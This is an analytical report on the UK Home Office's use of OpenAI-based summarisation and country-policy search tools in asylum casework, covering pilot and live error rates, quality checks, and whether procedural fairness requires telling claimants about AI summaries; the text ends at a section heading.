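# Fairness and legal challenges to the Home Office's use of ChatGPT models in asylum decisions

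## How an asylum claim is decided and where the two AI tools enter

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, decides who receives asylum in the United Kingdom. Since April 2026, all of its asylum caseworkers have had access to two tools that run on a large language model. This is a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to write new text. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of a claimant's asylum interview. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers caseworkers' questions about the countries that claimants have left. Caseworkers, not the tools, grant or refuse claims. The legal dispute concerns the text that the tools give caseworkers, which claimants never see.

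The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, obtained much of the public information about the tools through freedom of information requests and questions that two MPs put to ministers. The group also campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so the main source of documents in this debate also takes a side in it. In March 2026 it published a legal opinion by Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (the March opinion), and on 12 October 2026 it published its own findings, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (the October report).

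### From registration to refusal letter

The March opinion sets out four broad stages for an adult's claim: screening, substantive interview, decision and appeal. At screening, the claimant registers the claim, gives biometric data, answers a first set of questions and hands over any relevant documents. At the substantive interview, or main interview, the claimant has to lay out the whole case for protection. According to the Home Office's guidance for interviewers, *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025), the purpose of this interview is to obtain enough relevant information to establish, as far as possible, whether the claim can succeed.

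Interview conditions make precision difficult. Most main interviews now take place over video, sometimes with the interviewing officer at home and the interpreter on an audio-only line, according to *Regular procedure*, an account of the British asylum process (Lenegan, 2026). The Home Office supplies the interpreter. Claimants may bring a lawyer, but legal aid does not pay for the lawyer to attend in most adult cases, and few claimants can pay themselves. In March 2026 UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, published an audit of 60 interviews. In 19 of them, the full basis of the claim was still unclear at the end, and the Home Office decided many of those cases without a further interview.

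The Home Office usually makes an audio recording of the asylum interview and types it up. The transcript, called the interview record, can run to 50 pages or more. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the claimant or their lawyer can obtain the record, and that the claimant may correct it.

The record then goes to a caseworker, who has often never met the claimant. The Home Office divides casework by specialism, which, according to Lenegan, makes it increasingly likely that the interviewer and caseworker work in different regions. The caseworker weighs the record with any other evidence, such as medical reports, and with information about the claimant's country. The Home Office publishes country policy notes (officially Country Policy and Information Notes, or CPINs), which describe conditions in a country and set out how caseworkers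 should treat claims from it.

The caseworker can grant refugee status, humanitarian protection or limited permission to stay, or can refuse the claim. The decision is given in writing, and a refusal letter includes the reasons. A refused claimant can ordinarily appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge makes new findings on the facts and the law and can consider evidence the Home Office never had. In a judicial review, a court examines whether an official acted lawfully, not whether the decision was right.

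The asylum system was producing poor decisions before either tool reached all caseworkers. Lenegan notes that only 52% of decisions in 2024 met the Home Office's own standards in its internal checks, and the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported significant or fail-level errors in 42% of a sample from the year to May 2025. The system was also slow. Statistics for 2025 put the backlog of initial decisions at 64,426, of which 33,595 had waited more than six months. That backlog makes a tool that saves reading time appealing to the Home Office, but there is less room for a tool that omits information when caseworkers already miss some themselves.

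### The refugee test and the standard of proof

The test comes from the 1951 Refugee Convention. A refugee is a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot or, because of that fear, will not turn to that country for protection. The claimant must actually be afraid, and the fear must have a basis in fact. Evidence of the fear comes largely from the claimant's own account, but whether the fear has a basis in fact also depends on what is happening in their country.

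Section 32 of the *Nationality and Borders Act 2022*, which applies to claims made on or after 28 June 2022, splits the test into two steps with different standards of proof. The caseworker first asks whether, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), the claimant has a characteristic that could cause them to fear persecution, or is believed by persecutors to have it, and whether the claimant does fear persecution because of it. If both are true, the caseworker then asks whether there is a reasonable likelihood, which is a lower standard, that the claimant would face persecution on return and would lack protection from it. At this step the caseworker also considers whether the claimant could live safely in another part of the country.

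For example, a woman who says she organised for a banned opposition party has to show that, more likely than not, she did so and is afraid as a result. She then needs to show only a reasonable likelihood that the authorities would persecute her for it.

Before the Act, the lower standard of proof applied throughout, as the law firm Gherson explains in *The new split standard of proof in asylum cases* (2024). Doubts about a claimant's past now count more heavily against them. If a caseworker thinks it slightly more likely than not that the woman had nothing to do with the party, and that nobody believes she did, the caseworker stops at the first step, however dangerous the country is for party members.

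### Why a small detail can decide a claim

Many claimants have little evidence beyond their own account. The Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023), the guidance that caseworkers must follow, accepts that people may flee without documents and that persecutors do not always put threats in writing. Caseworkers therefore assess whether the account is sufficiently detailed, internally consistent, consistent with country information and the other evidence, and plausible. They apply these indicators to the "material facts", which are those at the core of the claim, such as a detention or party membership.

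The guidance warns against using the indicators mechanically. An account can be credible without meeting all of them. Trauma, shame, poor health and the passage of time can all affect memory, and the caseworker must give the claimant a chance to explain an inconsistency. Citing the Court of Appeal's ruling in Karanakaran (2000), the guidance also tells caseworkers not to ignore a fact merely because it is in doubt, and to give everything that could bear on the case its due weight, however small.

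Lenegan reports that inconsistencies in the details a claimant gives at interview are a common reason for refusal. A guide for appeal lawyers, co-written by Pickup and Nollet of the charity Asylum Aid, lists discrepancies from Home Office interviews first among disputes about past facts, before implausibility, missing corroboration and late evidence.

Under the Home Office guidance, rejecting one fact does not automatically mean rejecting the others, but a finding that someone was never genuinely active in politics will cast doubt on their account of being detained and tortured for political activity. A date, a place name or the order of two events can therefore matter much more than it seems to. A qualification can matter just as much. If another document puts the arrest in April, "I think it was March" conflicts with it less than "it was March" does.

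### The summary tool

The summary tool uses a model to extract and summarise information from the interview record, producing what the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) calls a "concise summary document". The department says the tool is meant to reduce the mental load of a long transcript and to help caseworkers get to know a case or return to one. Ministers say caseworkers still read the full record.

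The result also depends on the prompt, the written instructions for what the model should pick out and how it should present it. The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the department instructs the model to preserve hesitations and corrections, for example, or only to produce a clean narrative.

In the pilot, the summaries carried no references back to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the tool technically simple, and the Home Office said that it could revisit the choice. Some users said that the lack of references reduced the time they saved, presumably because they had to search the transcript for the passage behind each statement. Claimants can correct mistakes in the interview record, but they do not receive the summary that the caseworker reads, so they cannot correct mistakes that first arise there.

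The Home Office tested the tool in two eight-week rounds in 2024. In May and June, 60 caseworkers used it and 15 worked without it; in September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Users spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a saving of 32%, which implies roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The groups were small, logged their own work, and came from two units that the Home Office picked because they were available. In the pilot, specialists also checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew the 9% that they found inaccurate or incomplete. The tool went to all caseworkers in April 2026, three months later than first planned.

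### The policy search tool

The caseworker types a question into the policy search tool's chat window. The March opinion gives the hypothetical example of a question about the risk of violence against gay men in a given country and year. The tool searches the country policy notes and the Country of Origin Information Requests, a second set of Home Office country documents, and writes an answer. The caseworker reads the answer, but it is not shown to the claimant.

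Pilot users told the Home Office that this tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. The department says that caseworkers cannot decide a claim from the tool's answer alone and need to open the full document. In the written answer *Asylum* (2026), Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in April 2026 that the tool provides "the policy basis for decisions" but does not make them.

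The pilot of the policy search tool ran from October to December 2024, with 50 caseworkers using the tool and 30 working without it. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and about 25 while writing the decision. Caseworkers therefore use the tool at two stages of a claim. If an answer from the tool misses something before the interview, the interviewer may not think to ask a relevant question, and the claimant's answer will be missing from the interview record. All caseworkers have had the tool since July 2025.

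Country policy notes already summarise longer material, so *Automating the Hostile Environment*, a January 2026 policy paper from Open Rights Group, describes the tool's output as "summaries of summaries". A second summary cannot restore what the first left out, and it may lose some of the qualifications that the first kept. The paper adds that the notes are slow to update and that the tool draws almost exclusively on Home Office documents, which disadvantages anyone whose circumstances fall outside the common patterns. Caseworkers who read the notes directly also face those last two problems, but the tool adds the second round of summarising.

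The rollout dates do not support the October report's description of both tools as in use "in every asylum decision". Giving every caseworker access does not mean they use the tools in every case, and the Home Office can grant some claims without a main interview, so those claims have no transcript to summarise. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has produced.

### Generating text and retrieving it

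An ordinary document search returns a passage as its author wrote it, and the reader can look at the sentences on either side. A language model uses the prompt and the source text to write new text a word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation at each point. The source strongly influences those choices, and much of the output may be faithful to it, but nothing in the procedure ensures that a sentence in the summary matches anything in the transcript. The policy search tool first finds relevant documents and then writes new text about them.

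Suppose a claimant says that the police held her for two or three days, in March she thinks, after the second protest. Forty questions later, she corrects the month to April. A summary might state that police detained her for three days in March after a protest. Each detail has some basis in the record, but the summary omits her doubt about the length and her correction. If her written statement says April, the caseworker sees an inconsistency that the summary introduced. The model might also invent a detail, such as membership of the party behind the protest, an error called hallucination, or it might leave out the detention.

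Omissions are the hardest of these errors for a caseworker to catch. An invented party membership may contradict something else in the file, but a text that leaves out a detention can still read well. Illingworth observes that a reader must already know what should be there to notice an omission, and the person with that knowledge is the claimant.

Human summaries and ordinary searches have the same weaknesses. Anyone who condenses 50 pages has to leave things out, a tired official can overlook an answer on page 45, and a search can miss the right passage. The Home Office's defence is that the caseworker has the full record and the full country policy note, and uses the tools only as aids. The March opinion responds that the tools "funnel, filter and regurgitate" facts that the law obliges the caseworker to consider. That is a fair description of how the tools work, because the caseworker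 may first meet the claimant's evidence in words the claimant never used. Only measurement can show how often those words mislead. The Open Rights Group's January paper warns that the policy search tool could misquote and invent citations. Apart from one pilot user's complaint about missing references, though, it argues from how language models generally behave.

### Which model the Home Office uses

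Calling the Home Office tools "ChatGPT" is shorthand, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's public chat product and the tools are separate applications that reach an OpenAI model through Azure AI Foundry, a Microsoft cloud service. Sources differ on which model the tools use. The October report and Alsherif and Deen's June briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), name GPT-4o for both tools. The Open Rights Group's own January paper names GPT-4. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, which covers papers the campaign group Foxglove obtained under freedom of information law, refers to "a GPT-4-based model". Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) repeats WIRED's statement, which cites Open Rights Group documents, that the tools use the 2023 GPT-4 model.

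OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the month the first pilot began, so the accounts may describe different periods. Some writers may also be using "GPT-4" loosely for the whole family. The Home Office has not clarified which model it used. Its evaluation and its ministers' answers refer only to a "Large Language Model", and Illingworth, who reviewed both along with the guidance, concludes that no published government document names the model. The evidence for GPT-4o is somewhat stronger but not conclusive. The Open Rights Group, which obtained the documents, names GPT-4o in its October report, but the WIRED account that Bot Mutiny relayed on 27 October is more recent, cites documents from the same group and names the older model.

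The model's identity matters because the pilot figures came from a particular model and prompt. If the Home Office has changed either one since 2024, the figures are a weaker guide to the tools that caseworkers use today. The department says that the summary tool "does not learn and change based on user interaction", which the Open Rights Group calls unverified. The statement is plausible, because a model accessed through a cloud service does not ordinarily retrain itself on what users type. But Microsoft updates and replaces the models it offers, and Home Office staff can rewrite the prompt. Either change could alter the summaries.

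## What the October 2026 report found about errors and checks

The pilots tested the two tools in 2024, in a few units and under close supervision. The October report is the main public account of what has happened since. The Open Rights Group spent six months obtaining information from the Home Office and did not test either tool itself, so the report's error figures are the department's own. Most of the disagreement is over how to interpret them.

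### Where the figures come from

Between March and August 2026, Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Green MP Carla Denyer put eleven written questions to the Home Office and wrote to the minister twice. The Open Rights Group relied on the answers, on letters from Norris in June and his successor, Anna Turley, in August, and on six responses to freedom of information requests.

Illingworth counts ten freedom of information requests, five of which the Home Office refused because answering would cost too much. That leaves five requests, one fewer than the six responses in the other count. The sixth response could be a refusal that still contained useful information, or a second reply to one of the requests.

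In June 2026, the Information Commission, the freedom of information regulator formerly called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled on a request for more detail about the pilots. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allows the department to withhold the information it holds about the pilot evaluation, because the material relates to the making of government policy and because other people supplied some of it in confidence. Outsiders still depend on the short research note that the Home Office published in April 2025 for information about the pilots.

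### What the pilots measured

In the summary tool's pilot, caseworkers using the tool logged 334 cases and those working without it logged 95. For the policy search tool, the Home Office reports 270 cases with the tool and 214 without it. These are reasonable numbers for estimating an average time saving, but only 15 people in each round supplied the comparison cases for the summary tool, so one slow reader can noticeably shift the average.

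The opinion figures are based on much less evidence. After the first round, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey (43%). After the second, six of 45 did (13%), and the department left their answers out. The often-repeated finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries therefore almost certainly refers to six people out of 26. The Open Rights Group writes of "23% of caseworkers", which makes the finding sound broader than it was. The favourable figures have the same weakness. By the same arithmetic, 17 people wanted to keep using the tool, 20 said it helped them understand a case quickly, and 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information.

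The policy search survey had a higher response rate, with 39 responses (78%). Of those who answered, 79% were confident that the tool accurately represented the country policy note and 5%, or two people, were not. Just over half would have kept using it, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly. The survey measured users' opinions, not the tool's error rate. Specialists marked the summary tool's output for accuracy during its pilot, but the Home Office reports no equivalent marking of the search tool's answers. A caseworker who has not opened the full note has little basis for judging whether an answer omitted something from it.

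Because specialists checked every summary, the 9% they withdrew is the best accuracy figure from the pilots. The Home Office does not say how many summaries there were. If the number was close to the 334 logged cases, specialists withdrew about 30.

In *The Home Office’s new “ChatGPT-style” LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, an early response from the campaign group Foxglove, Campbell objected to the department's description of 9% as a "small proportion". On the day the evaluation appeared, Angela Eagle, then the minister responsible, told a radio station that the tool cut the time for summarising cases by nearly a third. Campbell also repeated a report by the news site Context that half of the pilot's users complained that the tool gave wrong information. That figure does not appear in the published evaluation, and it is hard to give it much weight without knowing how many people answered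 or how serious their examples were.

The Home Office also reported that the summary tool had not affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion of sampled decisions from both groups and attributed none of the failed decisions to the tool. The department did not publish the sample size. A larger problem is that specialists had already removed the worst summaries. The pilot tested how caseworkers decide claims with summaries that someone else had checked. Since April 2026 caseworkers have generally worked with unchecked summaries, and the pilot could not show whether the finding holds for those.

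The pilot also provided limited evidence about different groups of claimants. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between users and non-users of the summary tool, but the numbers were too small to test every other characteristic.

The Home Office was fairly frank about this in 2025, when it recommended fixing any limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages, and carrying out a full evaluation after deployment. Yet when an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate summaries away from caseworkers, Norris replied that the summary tool had become operational on 27 April 2026 and that arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out". A week earlier, when asked about error rates, Norris had repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% and said the department had agreed its evaluation methods with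 the Cabinet Office. That agreement offers some reassurance about the methods, but 26 survey responses are still limited evidence.

### The live sample

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live casework. According to Illingworth, who read the department's disclosures, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed.

If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would plausibly lie between about 17%, or roughly one summary in six, and 28%. This is the 95% range given by the Wilson method, a standard way of putting a margin of error round a proportion.

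The passes and failures add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. The review process probably explains part of the gap. Any summary that fails or that a specialist flags goes to a second review. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, so at least 11 of those had not failed the first time. If all 45 failures went to second review and the 11 flagged summaries are among the missing 19, eight summaries still have no known result. They may have been awaiting a decision when the Home Office answered the request.

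At the second review, 30 of the 56 summaries failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which quotes the full 20-page October report, gives Open Rights Group's conclusion that "22% and 15% of sampled summaries" were not fit for use. The 15% is 30 out of 203 summaries. The two percentages can't be added together because many summaries are counted in both.

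The choice between them considerably changes the comparison with the pilot. The ranges below all assume random sampling. The pilot's range uses the 334 logged cases in place of the number of summaries, which was not published.

| Measure | Failures | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: withdrawn before use | about 30 of 334 | 9% | 6% to 13% |
| Live sample: failed first review | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
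| Live sample: failed first review, leaving out the 19 | 45 of 184 | 24% | 19% to 31% |
| Live sample: failed first review, counting the 19 as failures | 64 of 203 | 32% | 26% to 38% |
| Live sample: failed second review | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between pilot and live use in the first-review figures. For the second-review figure, the ranges overlap and the evidence that the tool has become less accurate is weak. The Open Rights Group calls both live rates "significantly higher" than 9%, which in the statistical sense is clearly right for 22% and borderline for 15%.

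Until the Home Office explains why 26 of the 56 summaries that failed the first review did not fail the second, it is safer to quote both figures than to treat 15% as the corrected one. Either the reviewers often disagree about what an acceptable summary is, or the second review applies a different standard. The argument for preferring the lower figure is that a second review should remove the first reviewer's mistakes.

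### What makes a summary fail

The October report treats the test for failure as unclear, but Illingworth quotes a September disclosure in which the Home Office describes it. Specialists score each summary on five criteria. A summary fails if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it two or below for consistency, which measures whether its facts agree with the interview.

One of the remaining criteria is relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score it, but according to Illingworth a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

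Suppose a claimant describes her work for a banned party, a detention, and her escape, and the summary omits only the detention. Everything in the summary agrees with the transcript, so it can score well for consistency. A specialist might well call it useful for orientation, because it tells the caseworker what sort of claim this is. The summary would then pass despite a poor relevance score, even though the detention could decide the claim.

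Illingworth's point needs qualifying, because a specialist who notices that the detention is missing can still fail the summary by judging it not useful. Some of the 45 failures may have happened this way. But the outcome then depends on what each specialist thinks orientation requires, whereas a low consistency score fails a summary automatically.

The rule makes sense given the Home Office's stated purpose for the tool. If caseworkers read the whole interview record, the summary only has to introduce the case, and they will come across the detention in the transcript. The marking form assumes this full reading but does not test whether it happens. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the pilot's time saving, which the department measured in minutes spent reviewing transcripts.

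The relevance scores would show how often summaries omit important facts, and the department presumably has them for most of the 203. They would be more useful than the overall failure rate, because omissions are the errors caseworkers are least likely to catch.

### Why 22% and 9% may not measure the same thing

In the pilot, specialists withdrew summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. On the live form, an omission cannot cause a failure by itself, but an accurate and complete summary can now fail for not being useful. A badly organised summary might have been kept in the pilot but failed in 2026. Without the breakdown of reasons for the 45 failures, nobody outside the department can tell which change had the larger effect.

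The cases also differ, because the pilot covered only two units and the tool now serves every asylum caseworker. Longer interviews, different nationalities or poorer interpreting could make transcripts harder to summarise and raise the failure rate, even if the tool stayed the same. The department may also have changed the model or the prompt since the pilot.

It is unclear whether specialists drew the 203 summaries at random. The Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", an official term for spot checks, which can mean a random draw or whichever files were available. As an estimate for all the summaries, 22% is too high if specialists picked ones that looked doubtful, and too low if they mostly checked those from experienced caseworkers' simpler cases. The margin of error in the table covers only chance variation in a random sample, not bias in how the summaries were chosen.

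The comparison also lacks a human benchmark. Caseworkers miss things when they take notes, and the National Audit Office found significant or fail-level errors in 42% of sampled decisions before the summary tool's rollout. A caseworker's own summary of the same 50 pages might fail the same form fairly often, but the caseworker would have to read the transcript to write it.

The figures do not show how serious the failures were, or whether any claimant lost a case because of one. But in the live sample, the Home Office's own specialists, using its own form, rejected more than a fifth of the summaries they first looked at, from a tool the department had already given to everyone.

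### What "0.3%" means

The Open Rights Group states that specialists checked "just 0.3% of total generated summaries" between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool generated, so the percentage is based on an estimate of cases. The department handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months, and the 203 summaries checked equal 0.3% of that. Illingworth sets out the same calculation and says it is an estimate, and the Electronic Immigration Network also describes the 70,000 as estimated cases.

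The real number of summaries is probably much lower. The tool went live on 27 April, so the period contains just over three months of use, which cuts the estimate to about 55,000 and raises the share checked to nearly 0.4%. Handling a case in a given month also may not involve reading an interview transcript. The entire backlog of initial decisions in the 2025 statistics was 64,426, and the tool is unlikely to have summarised more interviews than that in its first few months. Specialists would have checked 1% of the summaries if there were 20,000, and 2% if there were 10,000.

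The share of summaries checked has little effect on the precision of the estimated failure rate. A random sample of 203 gives almost the same margin of error whether it comes from 10,000 summaries or 70,000. But the share matters a lot for protecting claimants, because specialists can only catch bad summaries among those they check. They checked every summary in the pilot. On any of these estimates, at least 98 in every 100 now reach a caseworker without a specialist's review. If the 22% rate applied to all summaries, about 220 of every 1,000 would fail a first review if they were checked.

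### How there can be a sample and "no quality assurance"

The Open Rights Group reports error rates from the Home Office's sampling and, in the same list of findings, states that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries. Read literally, these findings contradict each other, because having specialists mark 203 summaries on a form, with a second review, is a kind of quality assurance.

The group appears to mean that no routine check covers the accuracy of the summaries, and it has good evidence for that. The Home Office regularly reviews asylum interviews and decisions. In April, Norris told Parliament that these reviews cover, among other things, whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. In June he referred the MPs to the same monthly check, and according to Illingworth, Turley confirmed the position in August. A reviewer following it would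 check whether the caseworker had read the interview record, but could approve the decision without comparing the summary with that record.

The check might still catch some harm indirectly. If a summary left out a detention and the refusal letter did not address it, a reviewer who knew the file could mark the decision down. But the error would look like the caseworker's oversight, and people might not trace it to the tool. It would be fairer to word the finding as follows: the Home Office spot-checks some summaries and has no mandatory check on the rest.

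Caseworkers can also report problems to a dedicated inbox. Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. Specialists who looked for failures found 45 in 203 summaries, so seven reports from the whole workforce must be far from a full count. Illingworth's explanation is that all voluntary reporting tends to miss most problems. Busy caseworkers may also correct a mistake from the transcript without reporting it, in which case the system would be working as ministers describe, or they may not notice the mistake. The number of reports doesn't show which of these is happening.

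### The policy search tool

Far less is known about the accuracy of the policy search tool, although caseworkers have had it for longer. There is no error rate from live use to compare with the 22%.

The Home Office continued testing the tool for a while after its rollout. Norris told Parliament in mid-April 2026, and again on 28 April, that specialists were still testing it with the Country Policy and Information Team, which is responsible for the country policy notes. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Turley confirmed in her letter that the testing had ended by August. Both statements can be true if testing stopped between late April and August. The Home Office has not given Parliament any results from the testing.

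Ending the tests is harder to defend because the tool and its sources can change. Country policy notes are updated, so an answer that was accurate in March could be out of date by September if the tool searched an old version of a note or merged a new section with an old one. Testing once shows only that the tool worked on the documents and questions of that time.

The Home Office could use the search tool's logs to resume testing. Norris said in April that the tool logs all the questions caseworkers ask and that the Home Office can audit them. A specialist could put a few hundred of these questions to the tool and compare each answer with the relevant note. This would be simpler than marking interview summaries because the notes are fixed, published texts. But the log does not protect claimants if nobody reviews it, and the October report's finding that there is no quality control of the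 search tool's text seems accurate for the period after testing stopped.

The Home Office requires caseworkers to open the full country policy note, and a caseworker who does so will probably catch a misquotation. But the pilot's users saved 37 minutes per case on research, and some of that saving must have come from reading less of the notes. Some would also have come from finding the right page faster, and the pilot did not measure the two separately.

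### Whether the tools have made decisions faster

Ministers justify the tools mainly by the time they save. The Open Rights Group compared that claim with the Home Office's own data and found output moving the wrong way. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the average monthly number of initial substantive decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the mean time between the main interview and the decision was 29% longer. (This 42% has no connection with the National Audit Office's 42% error rate.)

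These figures give reason to doubt that the tools have already sped up the system, but they do not show that the tools slowed it down. The size of the fall suggests that something else did. If caseworkers put in the same total hours as the year before, a 42% fall in decisions would mean that each decision took about 72% more of their time. An optional summary and a search window seem unlikely to add that much, even if caseworkers spent a long time checking them. It is more plausible that there were fewer caseworkers or that staff were moved to other work.

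Waiting time is an even weaker guide. A claimant who received a decision in May 2026 may have had the interview in 2025, in which case most of the wait came before the summary tool went live. The mean wait also depends on which cases caseworkers choose. If a unit spends a few months clearing its oldest cases, the mean wait among its decisions rises, even though this helps the claimants who have waited longest. More than half of the 2025 backlog had already waited over six months.

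The Open Rights Group's own *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* describes several other pressures on the system, any of which could reduce the number of decisions. It lists low morale, high staff turnover and time targets, and cites the borders inspector's finding of deep problems in recruiting and training caseworkers. The article also argues that AI summaries and time targets increase speed but lower quality, leading later to appeals and staff departures. On that theory, the tools should have sped up decisions at first. The fall in output does not fit the theory well, unless the later effects had already outweighed the gain in speed within a few months.

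The Home Office's claim is not much better supported. Together, the two pilots suggest a saving of about an hour per case. That would add up across tens of thousands of cases, but it would not noticeably shorten a wait of several months, and caseworkers may have spent the time on other parts of the job. The Home Office acknowledged in 2025 that it needed a larger sample, and the full costs of deployment, before it could judge whether either tool was value for money. Because all caseworkers got the summary tool at about the same time, there is now no comparison group without it. The department could have introduced the tool unit by unit and measured the hours per decision in each, which would have shown at fairly low cost whether it saved time.

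### What the Open Rights Group asked for

The October report demands that the Home Office suspend both tools in asylum casework and help the claimants already affected. It also demands an independent audit of the tools' accuracy in live use, with published findings, and wants the Home Office to ask the borders inspector to open an inspection. It opposes any use of AI in asylum decisions without proper consultation and compliance with domestic and international law.

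There is a strong case for an audit because the department holds the marked forms, relevance scores and search logs, and an outside reviewer could answer most of the open questions from those alone. The Home Office has no plans for one because, as Illingworth quotes it, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". An audit's results may therefore go out of date quickly, but that is a weak reason not to have one, since the department considered the same tools ready for every caseworker in the country.

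Suspension is harder to judge on these figures. A first-review failure rate of 22% would be alarming if caseworkers relied on the summaries, but much less so if they all read the full record, as ministers say. The sample does not show which they do. The Home Office could take a less drastic step, which the group does not demand, and return to the pilot's arrangement of having specialists check every summary first. However, a specialist has to read the transcript to check a summary for omissions. That could take longer than the 23 minutes the tool saved each caseworker, since the pilot's comparison group took an average of about 72 minutes to review a transcript.

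## Whether claimants must be told about the AI summary and shown it

The Home Office does not tell claimants that the AI summary exists, though it could send them the summary with the interview record and ask for corrections. Unlike specialists, claimants could check the summary without first reading the transcript, because they already know what they said. It is disputed whether procedural fairness, the common-law duty to let people know and answer what may count against them, requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the summary and show it to them, and no court has decided the question.

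### What fairness requires in an asylum claim

The usual starting point is Doody (1993), a House of Lords case about prisoners serving mandatory life sentences. The Home Secretary set each prisoner's minimum term after reading a recommendation from the judges, which the prisoner never saw. Lord Mustill said that what fairness requires depends on the decision and its context. He said that people whom a decision may harm will very often have a right to make representations before or after it is made. They can seldom say anything useful without knowing what weighs against them, so the official will very often have to give them the gist of the case. The prisoners won the right to know what the judges had advised and to respond to it.

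The Home Office can point out that Lord Mustill in Doody required disclosure of the gist of a case, not the whole file, and accepted that a chance to respond may come after the decision. Claimants can point out that the undisclosed material in Doody was advice someone else had written to guide the decision-maker.

In Osborn (2013), a case about Parole Board hearings, the Supreme Court gave two reasons for the duty. Fair procedures tend to produce better decisions because the official receives all the relevant information and tests it properly. They also spare people the sense of injustice that comes from having no say. Both reasons apply to an AI summary that the claimant could correct in a few minutes.

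The courts have been strict about asylum interviews. In Thirukumar (1989), the Court of Appeal found it unfair to ask claimants to add to their case without letting them see their earlier answers, and Lord Justice Bingham said that only the highest standards of fairness would suffice. In Dirshe (2005), the same court held that a claimant with no publicly funded lawyer at the interview must be free to tape-record it, because the official's note would otherwise be the only account of what the claimant had said. Balajigari (2019), an immigration case rather than an asylum one, is relevant to adverse points generally. The Home Office had refused applicants settlement because it suspected dishonesty over their tax returns, and the Court of Appeal held that it should first have put the suspicion to them.

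Judges also review asylum decisions with "anxious scrutiny". The phrase comes from Bugdaycay (1987), where the House of Lords said that a decision that may put a life at risk needs "the most rigorous examination, to ensure that it is in no way flawed". In YH (Iraq) (2010), Lord Justice Carnwath said that the reasoning has to show that the official properly took into account every factor that might help the claimant. He added that the scrutiny can also count against a claimant, because believing contrived stories too readily does not help genuine refugees.

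Anxious scrutiny concerns how closely a court examines a decision, so it does not by itself determine which documents the Home Office must hand over. In the March opinion, Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that the considerations behind anxious scrutiny, above all the gravity of a wrong refusal, also raise the standard of fairness. That argument is orthodox, since fairness depends on context under Doody, but it leaves open what the higher standard requires.

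### The record and the summary

Under the Immigration Rules, the Home Office must make a written record of each asylum interview and give the claimant timely access to it. The claimant or a lawyer can compare the record with the audio recording, where there is one, and send written corrections. This is the modern form of the protection that the court gave in Dirshe, because it lets claimants challenge the official's version of the interview.

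Alsherif and Deen noted in June 2026 that claimants can neither see nor correct the AI summary. Corrections to the record may not reach the summary either, because the tool works from the transcript and corrections usually arrive later, in a separate letter. If a claimant writes in to say that the interpreter got a date wrong, a summary made from the original transcript will still contain the wrong date. The Home Office has published no operating procedure for the tool, so it is unclear whether anyone makes a new summary after a correction.

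The Home Office requires caseworkers to read the full record as well as the summary, so Illingworth goes further than the evidence in calling the summary the document that "the decision maker actually reads".

The department chose this arrangement before the rollout. In a 2025 freedom of information response that the March opinion reproduces, it said it had not told interviewees about the tool during the pilot and would not do so afterwards. Its reason was that the summary is "an additional aide" and does not remove the need to review the full transcript. The minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in a letter dated 7 August 2026, which the Open Rights Group published, that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim".

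The word "specifically" suggests that claimants may have had some general notice. The obvious place for it is the Home Office's privacy notice for everyone in the immigration system, *Borders, immigration and citizenship*. The October 2023 text says that parts of the department's processing "may involve degrees of automation" and that a trained officer or caseworker always takes complex or adverse decisions. It also says the department may use previous applicants' personal information to develop tools for assessing and processing applications. It does not mention AI summaries, so a claimant who read it would have no reason to think software had condensed their interview.

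The Home Office has updated the notice twice since then, according to the change log for its *Borders, immigration and citizenship* (2018). In January 2026 it revised the sections on how long it keeps data and how to get a copy. On 6 August 2026, the day before the date on Turley's letter, it revised the section on complaints. The log records no change about automation or AI.

HMRC, the tax authority, has published a fuller statement. According to Tax Journal's *HMRC update privacy notice*, its notice has a section on AI that says when HMRC will use it and that it does not replace human judgement. A similar Home Office notice would not tell claimants whether a caseworker had used the tool in their case, or let them check the result. It would need only a paragraph on a website, and would at least tell claimants that the tool might have been used, so that they could ask.

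### The argument for notice, an explanation and a copy

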